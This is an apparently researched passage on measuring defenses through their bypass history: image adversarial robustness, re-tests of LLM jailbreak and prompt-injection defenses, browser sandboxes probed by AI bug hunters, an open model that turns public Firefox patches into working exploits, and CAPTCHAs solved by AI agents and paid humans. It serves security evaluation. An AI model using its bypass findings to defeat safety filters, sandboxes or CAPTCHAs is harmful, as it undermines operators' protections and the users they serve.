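An attacker could make the 2018 model misclassify about half of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly, compared with about a fifth for the 2024 model. This is real progress, since the problem stayed the same, but the gain was 22 points by 2020 and only 8 over the next four years. The 2024 record was still the best on the leaderboard by corrected scores when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries were also from 2024.

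*MeanSparse* (2024) added a filtering step to the record-holding model and appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that took the new step into account brought the score down to 73.10%, so the addition had made the model slightly weaker. Bunzel's survey, published two years later, still calls the modified model the most robust and gives its accuracy as 75.28%. Anyone compiling a patch-and-bypass history should therefore check that each score reflects the latest adaptive test.

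Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the 2024 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained on 300 million artificial pictures and estimated how robustness grows with more data and computing power. They project that it levels off near 90%. In a small trial, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their labels. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target. But reaching even the human level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips, so scaling up existing methods will not achieve it.

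Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, by an amount that depends on the comparison. RobustBench's undefended model scores 94.78%, about one point above the 2024 record holder. Bunzel compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the best undefended model, which scores 99.5%, and found an average gap of 12 points. The average gap was 7.6 points against undefended models of the same or similar design. The 7.6-point gap is the better estimate of how much the training itself reduces accuracy, but the 12-point gap is closer to what a company gives up if it could have used the best classifier available. Even the 2024 record holder makes almost thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the 99.5% model.

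The protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues noted that a network trained against one kind of change gains only limited robustness to others. Large commercial systems still have the original problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to make AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, misread pictures. Across hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual content past a filter, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% over six models. They had no access to the models' inner workings and relied on Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 finding that a picture that fools one network often fools others.

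### What survived: randomized smoothing

A robust accuracy score can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. A *certificate* cannot, because it is a mathematical guarantee covering every attack within a stated limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives one way to obtain it. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If a noisy copy gets that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

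R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because altering the picture only moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies. If the center moves a distance d, the old and new clouds still overlap, so the probability of the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), no matter how the classifier labels the new copies. The original answer is guaranteed to win the vote as long as this minimum is above 50%. It is 61% at d = 0.5 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64.

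A radius of 0.64 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value can move by about 3 steps out of 255. The RobustBench threat model allows 8 steps per value, which can add up to a distance of 1.74, so this certificate would not cover many of those attacks. It also offers no useful protection against rotating the picture or covering part of it with a sticker, since such changes are usually much larger than the radius. And it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

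The defender also has to estimate p from a sample, which means running the classifier many times for each picture, and the guarantee then holds with high confidence instead of certainty. More noise widens the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that certificates usually guarantee much less robustness than attacks suggest a model has. They expect that gap to be wider for language models, which are larger and have no simple measure of how far apart two texts are.

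### The same test on language models

Researchers developed new defenses for language models and at first returned to static testing. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop *prompt injections*, in which someone plants text in a web page or email so that a model reading it acts against its user. The team used several kinds of automated attack and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

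| How the defense works | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
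| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks had succeeded far less often in static tests. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate against its own defense. The MELON results show most directly that knowing the defense helps an attacker, since the same kind of automated search had a success rate 19 percentage points higher once the attacker had read how the defense worked.

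These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team tested each one on tasks like those its inventors had used. They also can't show whether successive defenses are getting harder to break or making no progress. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. A defense that lengthened an attack from five minutes to a week could still appear in the table with a 95% attack success rate. Measuring that difference requires records of attackers' effort, which exist for some deployed AI safeguards.

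The twelve defenses rest on four different mechanisms, so no single technical flaw explains all the results. Among defenses that share a mechanism, though, old causes reappear. The filters are neural networks, and attackers could fool the filter and the model together, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors in 2017. The three training defenses used examples prepared with known or weak attacks, and attackers found others. Across mechanisms, the recurring fault was in the testing, which had relied on fixed lists or on general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defense.

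### Does a shared cause condemn the class or the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues criticized how inventors had tested the defenses they broke, but allowed that some versions of the same techniques might improve robustness. The history of randomized defenses supports this caution. Carlini and Wagner called randomness promising in 2017, and a year later attacks reduced several randomized defenses to zero accuracy. Rejecting randomness altogether at that point would have been a mistake, because randomized smoothing arrived in 2019 with a proof of robustness. The failed defenses had used randomness to confuse the attacker, whereas smoothing uses it to average out the effect of the attacker's change. Although both used randomness, they relied on different assumptions and so belonged to different defense classes.

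Adversarial training also recovered from early failures. Early versions trained on weak or ready-made attacks and failed against stronger ones. The method held up only when defenders kept running new searches for the worst attack throughout training. The language model defenses in the training group resemble the early versions, so their failure doesn't settle whether a better version would work. Building one will be harder, however, because finding strong attacks on a language model is slow, and this kind of training would need an enormous number of them.

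Sometimes a defense's mechanism is at fault as well as its testing. If a defense drops to the level of an undefended model as soon as attackers take its mechanism into account, the mechanism was only confusing attackers who hadn't done so. This happened to defensive distillation, to most of the conference defenses with obfuscated gradients, and to k-Winners-Take-All, whose inventors could have known about the problem. After that many attempts, it is fair to conclude that hiding gradients cannot provide robustness against an informed attacker. The random-dropout detector, however, still forced attackers to make much larger changes in an adaptive test, so it had some effect, though too little to meet its goal.

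A shared cause should therefore count against a defense class when it lies in the mechanism that defines the class and little protection remains after a competent adaptive test. If the cause lies in the testing, the published claims are unreliable, but the class hasn't been properly tested. Without an impossibility theorem, failed defenses can't prove that every other version will fail.

Someone choosing a defense today can still use the failures as a base rate. The four large re-tests covered 44 defenses, and only two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as originally claimed. The re-testers did not pick defenses at random, so the true failure rate may be lower than 42 in 44. But a new defense that only its inventors have tested deserves little trust, even if they report adaptive attacks, and the best evidence for this is the 2020 re-test of thirteen defenses.

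### Why language model defenses will get fewer re-tests

The record of image defenses is informative because outsiders could check claims quickly. Nicholas Carlini, who took part in every re-test described here, said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked. He demonstrated this on a defense from a leading security conference, where changing one character of the inventors' test code cut accuracy to 5%. He said he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for language models.

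The difficulty is partly that automated attacks on text are weak and slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard method sends a model 256,000 queries to produce one short string. On a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A re-test without human attackers can therefore miss bypasses, and most research groups can't run one with several hundred people.

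The old warning signs of a faulty test are also less reliable for language models. If an attacker with no limits fails against an image classifier, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks often fail even against undefended language models, so the same result there reveals very little. Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder, because researchers commonly ask another AI model whether an answer was harmful, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be fooled by attackers (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*). Companies also update their models without announcement, which can make it impossible to repeat a test on the same system.

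Even so, the defenses themselves are not necessarily worse. Rando and colleagues mention the view that jailbreaks may be an easier problem than adversarial examples, because the defender only has to prevent certain behavior and doesn't need a correct answer for every input. Carlini accepted in the same talk that text might be easier to defend than images, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defense had succeeded.

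A clean record is weaker evidence for a language model defense than for an image defense, because fewer competent people attack it. Suppose that a re-test exposes every unsound defense and no sound one, and that we start out 50% confident that a defense is sound. If an unsound image defense has an 80% chance of being re-tested within a year, a year without a reported break raises our confidence to 83%. If the chance for an unsound language model defense is 20%, the same year raises it only to 56%. These percentages are invented, but the gap will persist until outsiders can test language model defenses about as easily as image defenses. For now, the log for a language model defense should also list everyone outside the original team who has attacked it.

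## Checking whether patches remove whole kinds of flaw: browser sandboxing

A defender who learns of a bypass can correct the one mistake that let the attacker in, or change the design so that mistakes of that kind no longer help attackers. Readers can't tell which happened from a log entry marked only "fixed". New mistakes keep turning up in programs with millions of lines of code, so defenders who correct them one at a time may never catch up, but a design change can end a whole series of bypasses at once. Browser makers have done both since 2008 and written about the results in unusual detail.

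### Two flaws instead of one

Browsers have to run code from web pages they can't trust. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) conceded that perfect code is almost impossible in a project as large as Chrome, so Google designed the browser on the assumption that some pages would take over part of it. Barth, Jackson and Reis describe the design in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. A *rendering engine* draws pages and runs their code inside a sandbox, a process with few privileges, while a separate *browser kernel* deals with the operating system. An attacker who hijacks the rendering engine still needs a second flaw that leads out of the sandbox to read the user's files or install software.

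Barth and colleagues found that about 70% of the most serious browser flaws, those that let an attacker run any code, were in the rendering engine. The sandbox does not remove those flaws. Reis, Barth and Pizano (2009), in *Browser Security*, claim only that it makes them less severe. A flaw in the rendering engine is therefore not a sandbox bypass, and a log should count the two separately.

According to Softpedia (2012), nobody had publicly escaped Chrome's sandbox until Google offered prizes for doing so at its Pwnium contest in March 2012. Two researchers then succeeded. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) counts six flaws in one of the exploits, and Pwnie Awards' *The 2012 Pwnie Winner For Best Client-Side Bug* counts at least 14 in the other. Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) reports that in October the researcher who wrote the six-flaw exploit won $60,000 for a new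 one that needed only two.

The shorter chain does not establish that escaping became much simpler in seven months, because the length of a chain depends on which flaws a researcher happens to find, and one very good flaw can replace several minor ones. The three and a half quiet years before the contest are just as hard to interpret without a count of attempts.

Google blocked both March exploits within a day. It also planned broader hardening, according to Vulners' *Google Fixes Second Set of Chrome Bugs Used in Pwnium Contest*. The 14-flaw exploit shows why deciding what to harden is difficult. Most serious browser exploits corrupt memory, meaning they make the program read or write where it shouldn't. This one involved no memory corruption, according to the Google write-up that Nytro (2012) reposted in *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)*. It would therefore still have worked if Google had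 removed every memory error from Chrome in 2011.

### Measures aimed at a kind of flaw

The 2008 design protected the computer from websites but did little to protect websites from one another. behuve-research's *Chrome's Security Architecture* explains that an attacker who took over the rendering engine could get data belonging to the user's bank from the browser kernel, because the kernel relied on the rendering engine to keep sites apart.

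In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in processors that could let a web page read other data held in the same process. Browser makers couldn't repair the processors, so Google's main response was *Site Isolation*, which puts each website in its own process, with other sites' data out of reach. By July 2018 it was on for nearly all desktop Chrome users, and it increased memory use by 10% to 13%. In a 2019 lecture, *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, the project's technical lead, Reis, asks "Just fix all the security bugs?" and recommends pursuing long-term improvements as well. Spectre supports his recommendation, because fixing Chrome's own bugs would not have helped, however many were fixed.

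Site Isolation has flaws too. Firefox also separates sites, and in August 2026 Mozilla fixed a site-isolation flaw in its graphics code that an outsider had reported. But attackers now have to find such a flaw to get other sites' data, which they didn't need to do before 2018.

Google's next target was the *use-after-free* flaw, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. In 2022 Google introduced MiraclePtr, which prevents that memory from being reused while certain parts of the program still refer to it. Google expected this to make about half of the use-after-free flaws in Chrome's privileged browser process unexploitable, and in January 2024 it reported 57%. Critical use-after-free flaws still appear in Google's release notes for each of Chrome 151, 152 and 153, all from the summer and early autumn of 2026. MiraclePtr has therefore reduced the problem but not eliminated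 it, roughly as its designers predicted.

V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, needed a different approach. The V8 team wrote in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the rendering process, and that 60% of the flaws responsible were in V8. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language, one that rules out most memory errors, would not have helped because, as SecurityWeek explains, the flaws are subtle logic errors that only later lead to memory corruption.

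So Google built a second sandbox inside the first to confine V8's working memory and keep corruption there from spreading to the rest of the process. When Google began paying for reports of bypasses in 2024, the V8 team called the new sandbox a sort of "beta" and acknowledged that it was not yet a strong barrier. It's too early to say that it has removed a whole kind of flaw.

Memory-safe languages can still prevent many flaws elsewhere. Android Authority describes a move toward Rust, one such language, as Google's long-term plan for Chrome. Mozilla has used Rust in Firefox for years but can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. It also notes that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw, though very common ones.

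Firefox provides the clearest evidence that a design change can close an escape route completely. Several researchers had escaped its sandbox by tampering with shared objects that privileged code relied on. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the team stopped fixing these escapes one by one and instead locked the objects by default. According to the logs, AI models searching Firefox for new escapes in 2026 tried this route many times, and the design blocked every attempt.

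The absence of new bypasses is meaningful because capable attackers with access to the source code looked for one and failed. Mozilla ran the test on its own product, and a better attacker might still find a bypass. Even so, these failures are evidence about a whole kind of flaw, whereas similar failures against a fix for a single mistake would show only that the mistake was gone.

### Do old flaws run out?

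Patching single flaws could eventually succeed without a change of design if the supply of flaws were limited. The decline that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD suggests that the supply can be limited, but that patching takes a long time to exhaust it. They traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version where it first appeared, and 62% were already present in the first version they studied. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of those older flaws.

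OpenBSD's developers care more about security than most, so other programs may improve more slowly. Fading interest in old code could also explain part of the decline.

Google has similar evidence from Android. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, argue that the density of vulnerabilities falls exponentially as code ages. They estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, depending on which measurements of vulnerability lifetimes they use. That implies a half-life of 1.7 to 2.8 years, close to the OpenBSD figure.

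If most flaws are in new code, a company can reduce them quickly by writing new code in a safer language, without changing the old code. Android's developers did this. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't fall merely because other kinds of flaw became more common.

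Vander Stoep (2025) estimated in *Rust in Android* that Rust code has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. These figures imply a ratio of 5,000 to 1, but the true ratio could be well below that because the Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines of fairly recent code. The implied ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

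The claim that old code is safer than new code is less certain. Researchers can count only the flaws that somebody has found, and a flaw that has survived years of testing is hard to find. In 2026 AI models found flaws in Firefox that were 15 and 20 years old, and SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports a similarly old one in Chrome. Old code is probably still safer on average, but by less than the earlier data suggested.

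### The objection that new code replaces every flaw

Skeptics of patching point out that developers add new flaws while removing old ones. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, code added after the first version made up 39% of the final version and contained 38% of the reported vulnerabilities. The newer code therefore had about as many reported vulnerabilities per line as the original code, even though people had had less time to examine it.

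Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a year to a browser, and people find and remove 20% of the flaws present each year. The number of flaws settles at 500, because 20% of 500 is 100. From then on, developers add flaws as fast as others remove them, as the skeptics say.

Suppose that better tools raise the share removed to 80%. The number of fixes rises from 100 a year to 400, then drops to 160, 112 and 102, and eventually returns to 100. The stock settles at 125, a quarter of what it was, but someone who looked only at the fixes would see a crisis followed by a return to normal.

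In the long run, then, the number of fixes reflects how fast developers add flaws, not how many remain. Patching alone won't bring the stock to zero while new code keeps adding flaws, as the objection holds, but it doesn't follow that patching achieves nothing. Getting close to zero requires reducing the supply of new flaws, as Rust does for memory errors. The gains could also be reversed. If developers used AI to write so much code that the supply rose to 400 flaws a year, the stock would climb back to 500 despite the better tools.

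Mozilla raises a version of this worry. It thinks Firefox has a limited number of flaws partly because people designed it to be understandable, and warns that AI-assisted development could make programs too complicated for people to follow. Flaws might then become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

### Real attacks and bounties

Flaws matter most when criminals or spies use them. In 2021, attackers exploited 14 flaws in Chrome's open-source base before a fix existed, a record at the time, by the count of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws. Ten of them gave control of the rendering process and only two led out of the sandbox. (Attackers can also escape through a flaw in the operating system, which a count of browser flaws omits.) By the later count of Google's threat intelligence group, exploited flaws across all browsers fell from 17 in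 2023 to 11 in 2024.

A rise in this count can be a sign that the defense is working. Taylor (2022), in Google's *What's up with in-the-wild exploits?*, listed several possible reasons for the increase up to 2021. One was that Site Isolation and similar barriers had forced attackers to use several flaws where one used to be enough. If each attack needs twice as many flaws, the count doubles with no increase in attacks. Vendors had also become more open about exploitation, and some attacks never become known, so neither the rise nor the later fall shows much about the sandbox.

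Rising bounties are weak evidence that sandbox escapes have become harder to find. Google's top award for a full escape was $60,000 in 2012. In August 2024 it raised the maximum to $250,000, about three times as much after inflation. A company raises a bounty when it wants more reports, perhaps because escapes have become harder to find or because rival buyers are paying more. Individual awards vary too much to reveal a trend. Google paid $25,000 for a critical flaw fixed in Chrome 152 (Google, 2026), and its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists $2,500 for one in Chrome 153 a few weeks later.

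### AI systems search the browsers, 2026

By early 2026, the record suggested that design changes had closed some attack routes and narrowed others, while individual patches were slowly reducing the number of older flaws. AI systems then began finding enough flaws to seriously test browser makers' claims about those that remained.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), the same search led Mozilla to fix more than 100 bugs in total, most of them unrelated to security.

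Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the April fixes, 271 came from the first search with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, but it bases that rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't check whether anyone could turn the crash into an attack. Most of these flaws would still leave an attacker inside the sandbox.

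Google built its own bug-finding system around its Gemini models, and its fixes also rose sharply. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Google as saying that such an increase "is not a sign of failure."

Google is right that better searching would produce a surge in flaws found even if Chrome were no worse than before. But the surge would look the same whether the supply of flaws was limited or endless. With the same search effort, the number found should fall over time if searching is using up a limited supply, and stay high if it isn't.

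For Chrome, the early signs favor a limited stock of flaws. Versions 149 and 150 averaged 536 fixes each. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 151 lists 370, and the next two versions had 327 and 230. The last drop probably doesn't mean much, because Google was moving to a faster schedule, which HotHardware describes as two major versions a month. Chrome's build numbers rise roughly with time, and they advanced by 55 between versions 151 and 152 but by only 33 between 152 and 153. The interval therefore shrank by about 40% while the number of fixes fell by 30%, so the rate of fixing may have risen.

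Firefox's totals are even harder to compare. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 167 fixes in Firefox 159, released on October 27. In April, Mozilla's public list for Firefox 150 grouped 316 internally discovered bugs into three entries. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each such bug, and warns that entry counts are not a reliable measure of security. Comparing those counts would make Firefox look much less secure than it was in April.

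Mozilla has also halved the time between major versions, so it is fairer to compare Firefox 150 with two recent versions combined. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), bringing the total for the two versions to 244, compared with at least 316 for Firefox 150. That is a modest decline after six months of intensive searching. It is also unclear how much searching each total reflects, because neither company publishes the computing time it spends.

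New models also find flaws that earlier ones missed. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber had discovered 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some may have been in code written since April. Any older flaws would mean that the spring search had exhausted only those that the models available then could find. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all the flaws.

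The stock of flaws currently seems limited but large, and new code keeps adding to it. The age of some flaws supports this, since a flaw from 2006 must come from the old stock, and removing it is a permanent gain. Mozilla has also started checking new code with AI before release, which should reduce the number of flaws added. If the number of flaws found is still at October's level a year from now, with similar models and effort, the case for a limited stock will look much weaker.

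Sandboxing's designers assumed from the start that the rendering engine would have flaws, so none of this makes it a failing defense class. The relevant evidence is sandbox escapes, which have continued. Mozilla fixed one in August that an outsider had reported, Firefox 158 fixed more, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) highlights three high-severity flaws in Firefox 159 that could let an attacker past the sandbox. A yearly count of only the escapes, with the effort each took, would be more useful than any of the totals.

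### When the patch helps the attacker

Fixing flaws in bulk also gives attackers many repairs to study. The code of Firefox and most of Chrome is public, so attackers can work out a flaw from its repair before users have installed the update. Security engineers call this period the *patch gap*, and exploiting it used to take rare skill.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, up to 48 hours per attempt to compromise a version of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. The model compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, just visiting a web page exposed a file on the visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team spent over $100,000 in total, much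 of it on preparation.

In October 2026, Firefox was nowhere near Mozilla's old goal of making attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers, at least during the patch gap. The number of remaining flaws can evidently fall while attacks become cheaper, because the same advance in AI helps both attackers and defenders, and attackers need only one working exploit chain.

Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the attempts might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model. The failure is some evidence that Chrome was harder to attack, but it covers only one product and doesn't show which of Chrome's defenses made the difference.

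To shorten the gap, both companies now ship security updates weekly, and Google is testing two a week. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla also plans to release fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times. An attacker who studied the latest fixes would then learn about a flaw in the rendering code or in the sandbox, but not both at once.

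The plan to stagger releases makes good use of the sandbox's basic design, but it would not have stopped the October attacks by itself. Against the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 had combined a flaw revealed by a public fix with another that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Staggered releases can keep attackers from learning both flaws in a chain from Mozilla's own patches, but attackers can still complete the chain with any unpublished sandbox escape that remains in the code.

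## Checking whether the assumption behind a defense still holds: CAPTCHAs

Browser makers can repair most flaws because the flaws are in code they control. But a CAPTCHA depends on its puzzle being easy for people and hard for computers, and its operator can't control what computers are able to do. If the puzzle stops meeting that condition, the CAPTCHA will fail even if its code has no mistakes.

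### The assumption and the room it leaves for patches

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people pass and that no program can pass often without solving an open problem in AI. They conceded that nobody can prove a program will fail at a task people can do, because the human brain is, mechanically speaking, a program that does it. A problem therefore counts as hard if AI researchers agree that it is, and many of those researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

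Cryptographers rely on unproven assumptions too, but they can respond to faster computers by using longer keys. The nearest equivalent for a CAPTCHA is to require several puzzles in a row. Von Ahn and colleagues showed that if people solve a puzzle more often than programs do, by any margin, repeating the test can tell them apart almost perfectly. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is people's success rate and η is the best program's.

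Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles and programs solve 10%. Requiring two right answers out of three lets in 97% of people and 3% of programs. If programs improve to 80%, it takes more than 130 puzzles to let in 95% of people and only 5% of programs. Once programs also solve 90%, no number of puzzles can separate them from people by score.

Every CAPTCHA patch must keep the puzzle easy for people and hard for machines. Designers can distort the letters further or invent a new kind of puzzle, but nearly everyone must still be able to solve the result within seconds. Yan and El Ahmad (2011), in *Captcha Robustness*, give the usual target as at least 90% success for people and at most 0.01% for automated attacks. People's eyesight and patience stay about the same while AI improves, so the range of usable puzzles shrinks however skilled the designers are.

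### Distorted text, 2003 to 2014

The 2003 paper used Yahoo's puzzle, a single distorted word, as its example of text that people read better than programs. That same year, Mori and Malik reported in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* a program that read the word correctly 92% of the time and solved 33% of a harder version that asked for three words.

Sites switched to harder text, and for some years the best-run ones stayed ahead of attackers. In December 2009 news spread of a program that could solve about 18% of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs to many websites. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and the program's author had not caught up by the following summer. The owner of one solving business told Motoyama and colleagues that automated solving was "a big waste of time." They argued from cases like reCAPTCHA's that the contest favored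 defenders, because a site can change its puzzles quickly while the attacker has to build a program that reads the new ones.

In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) then attacked fifteen schemes used on popular sites. They considered the 0.01% target too ambitious and called a scheme broken if a program solved at least 1% of its puzzles. By that standard they broke thirteen, all but Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA. They solved at least half the puzzles in five of the thirteen, and they broke seven without a new algorithm.

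Someone judging the class in 2011 could reasonably have concluded that careful design worked, but reCAPTCHA had kept programs out partly by being too hard for people. In an earlier study, people solved only 72% to 75% of its puzzles, short of the 90% target, compared with 89% to 98% for four of the broken schemes.

The decisive advance came from a system that Google had built to read house numbers in street photographs, which Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) described in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The team, which included reCAPTCHA staff, also tried it on reCAPTCHA's distorted text, and at some settings it matched or beat people. In December 2014 Google announced that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and concluded that such text was, on its own, "no longer a dependable test"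 (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Identifies Robots Through Behavior*). Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for their 2011 study that its design advice is obsolete, because general methods of breaking text CAPTCHAs have arrived.

Someone reading a log of CAPTCHA bypasses up to 2011 would have had little warning of this, because patches were arriving quickly and the strongest schemes were holding. The better evidence was how fast computers were improving at reading images of any kind, which the log didn't cover. Anyone judging a defense that assumes machines can't do a task should follow research on that task as closely as they follow attacks on the defense.

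### Pictures and newer puzzles, 2014 to 2026

Many sites moved on to photographs and asked visitors to pick out the squares containing an object such as a bus. In 2016 researchers solved about 71% of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved all of them, and found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and bots had to solve to get through.

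By then machines were often better than people at the older kinds of puzzle. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) reported accuracy of 85% to 100% for bots and 50% to 85% for people. The human scores for distorted text were low partly because they measured agreement among participants, and answers that differed only in capitalization counted as disagreement. But the bots were also faster, though only slightly on reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, which took them 17.5 seconds and people 18.

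*Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September 2026) reported that free AI models running on an ordinary laptop passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. In separate tests, the models answered only about half of the individual puzzles exactly right, but reCAPTCHA allows more than one attempt and seems to accept some near misses. Google has little room left for a patch. It could serve only the harder of its two kinds of picture puzzle, but the models still passed 88% of the sessions with only that kind.

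Newer puzzles, which ask visitors to drag, rotate or rearrange things, leave a wider gap between people and AI. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested twenty kinds of these puzzles and found that people succeeded 93.3% of the time, while every AI agent did far worse. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *CaptchaAgent* (2026) also tested agents on puzzles like these.

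| Study | Puzzles | AI system | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, March | Mixed | Qwen3-VL, an open model | 39.3% |
| | The same | Qwen3-VL after training on CAPTCHAs | 84.2% |
| Song and colleagues, June | Ten kinds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% |
| | Harder versions of five kinds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0% |
| | Eight kinds, with a check on how the agent clicked and dragged | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% |
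| *CaptchaAgent*, October | The *Open CaptchaWorld* puzzles | An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% |

The low scores are weak evidence of a lasting gap. Anthropic and Google have both since released stronger models than those in the table. The open model gained 45 percentage points from training, so an agent that fails a new puzzle may only lack training. These are mostly static tests in the earlier sense, because few of the agents had been prepared for the defense they faced.

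### A bypass that needs no machine

Attackers can also pay people to solve the puzzles. The CAPTCHA then works as designed, because a human did solve it, but the bulk sign-up still goes ahead.

Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight such services and also signed up as workers. The typical answer took 14 seconds, and 86% to 89% of answers were right at all but one service. Advertised wages had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008 and $0.75 in 2010, and some workers earned only $0.50. Customers paid $1 to $20 per thousand. When the security company F5 later tried the work at the service 2Captcha, it earned about $0.40 per thousand, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

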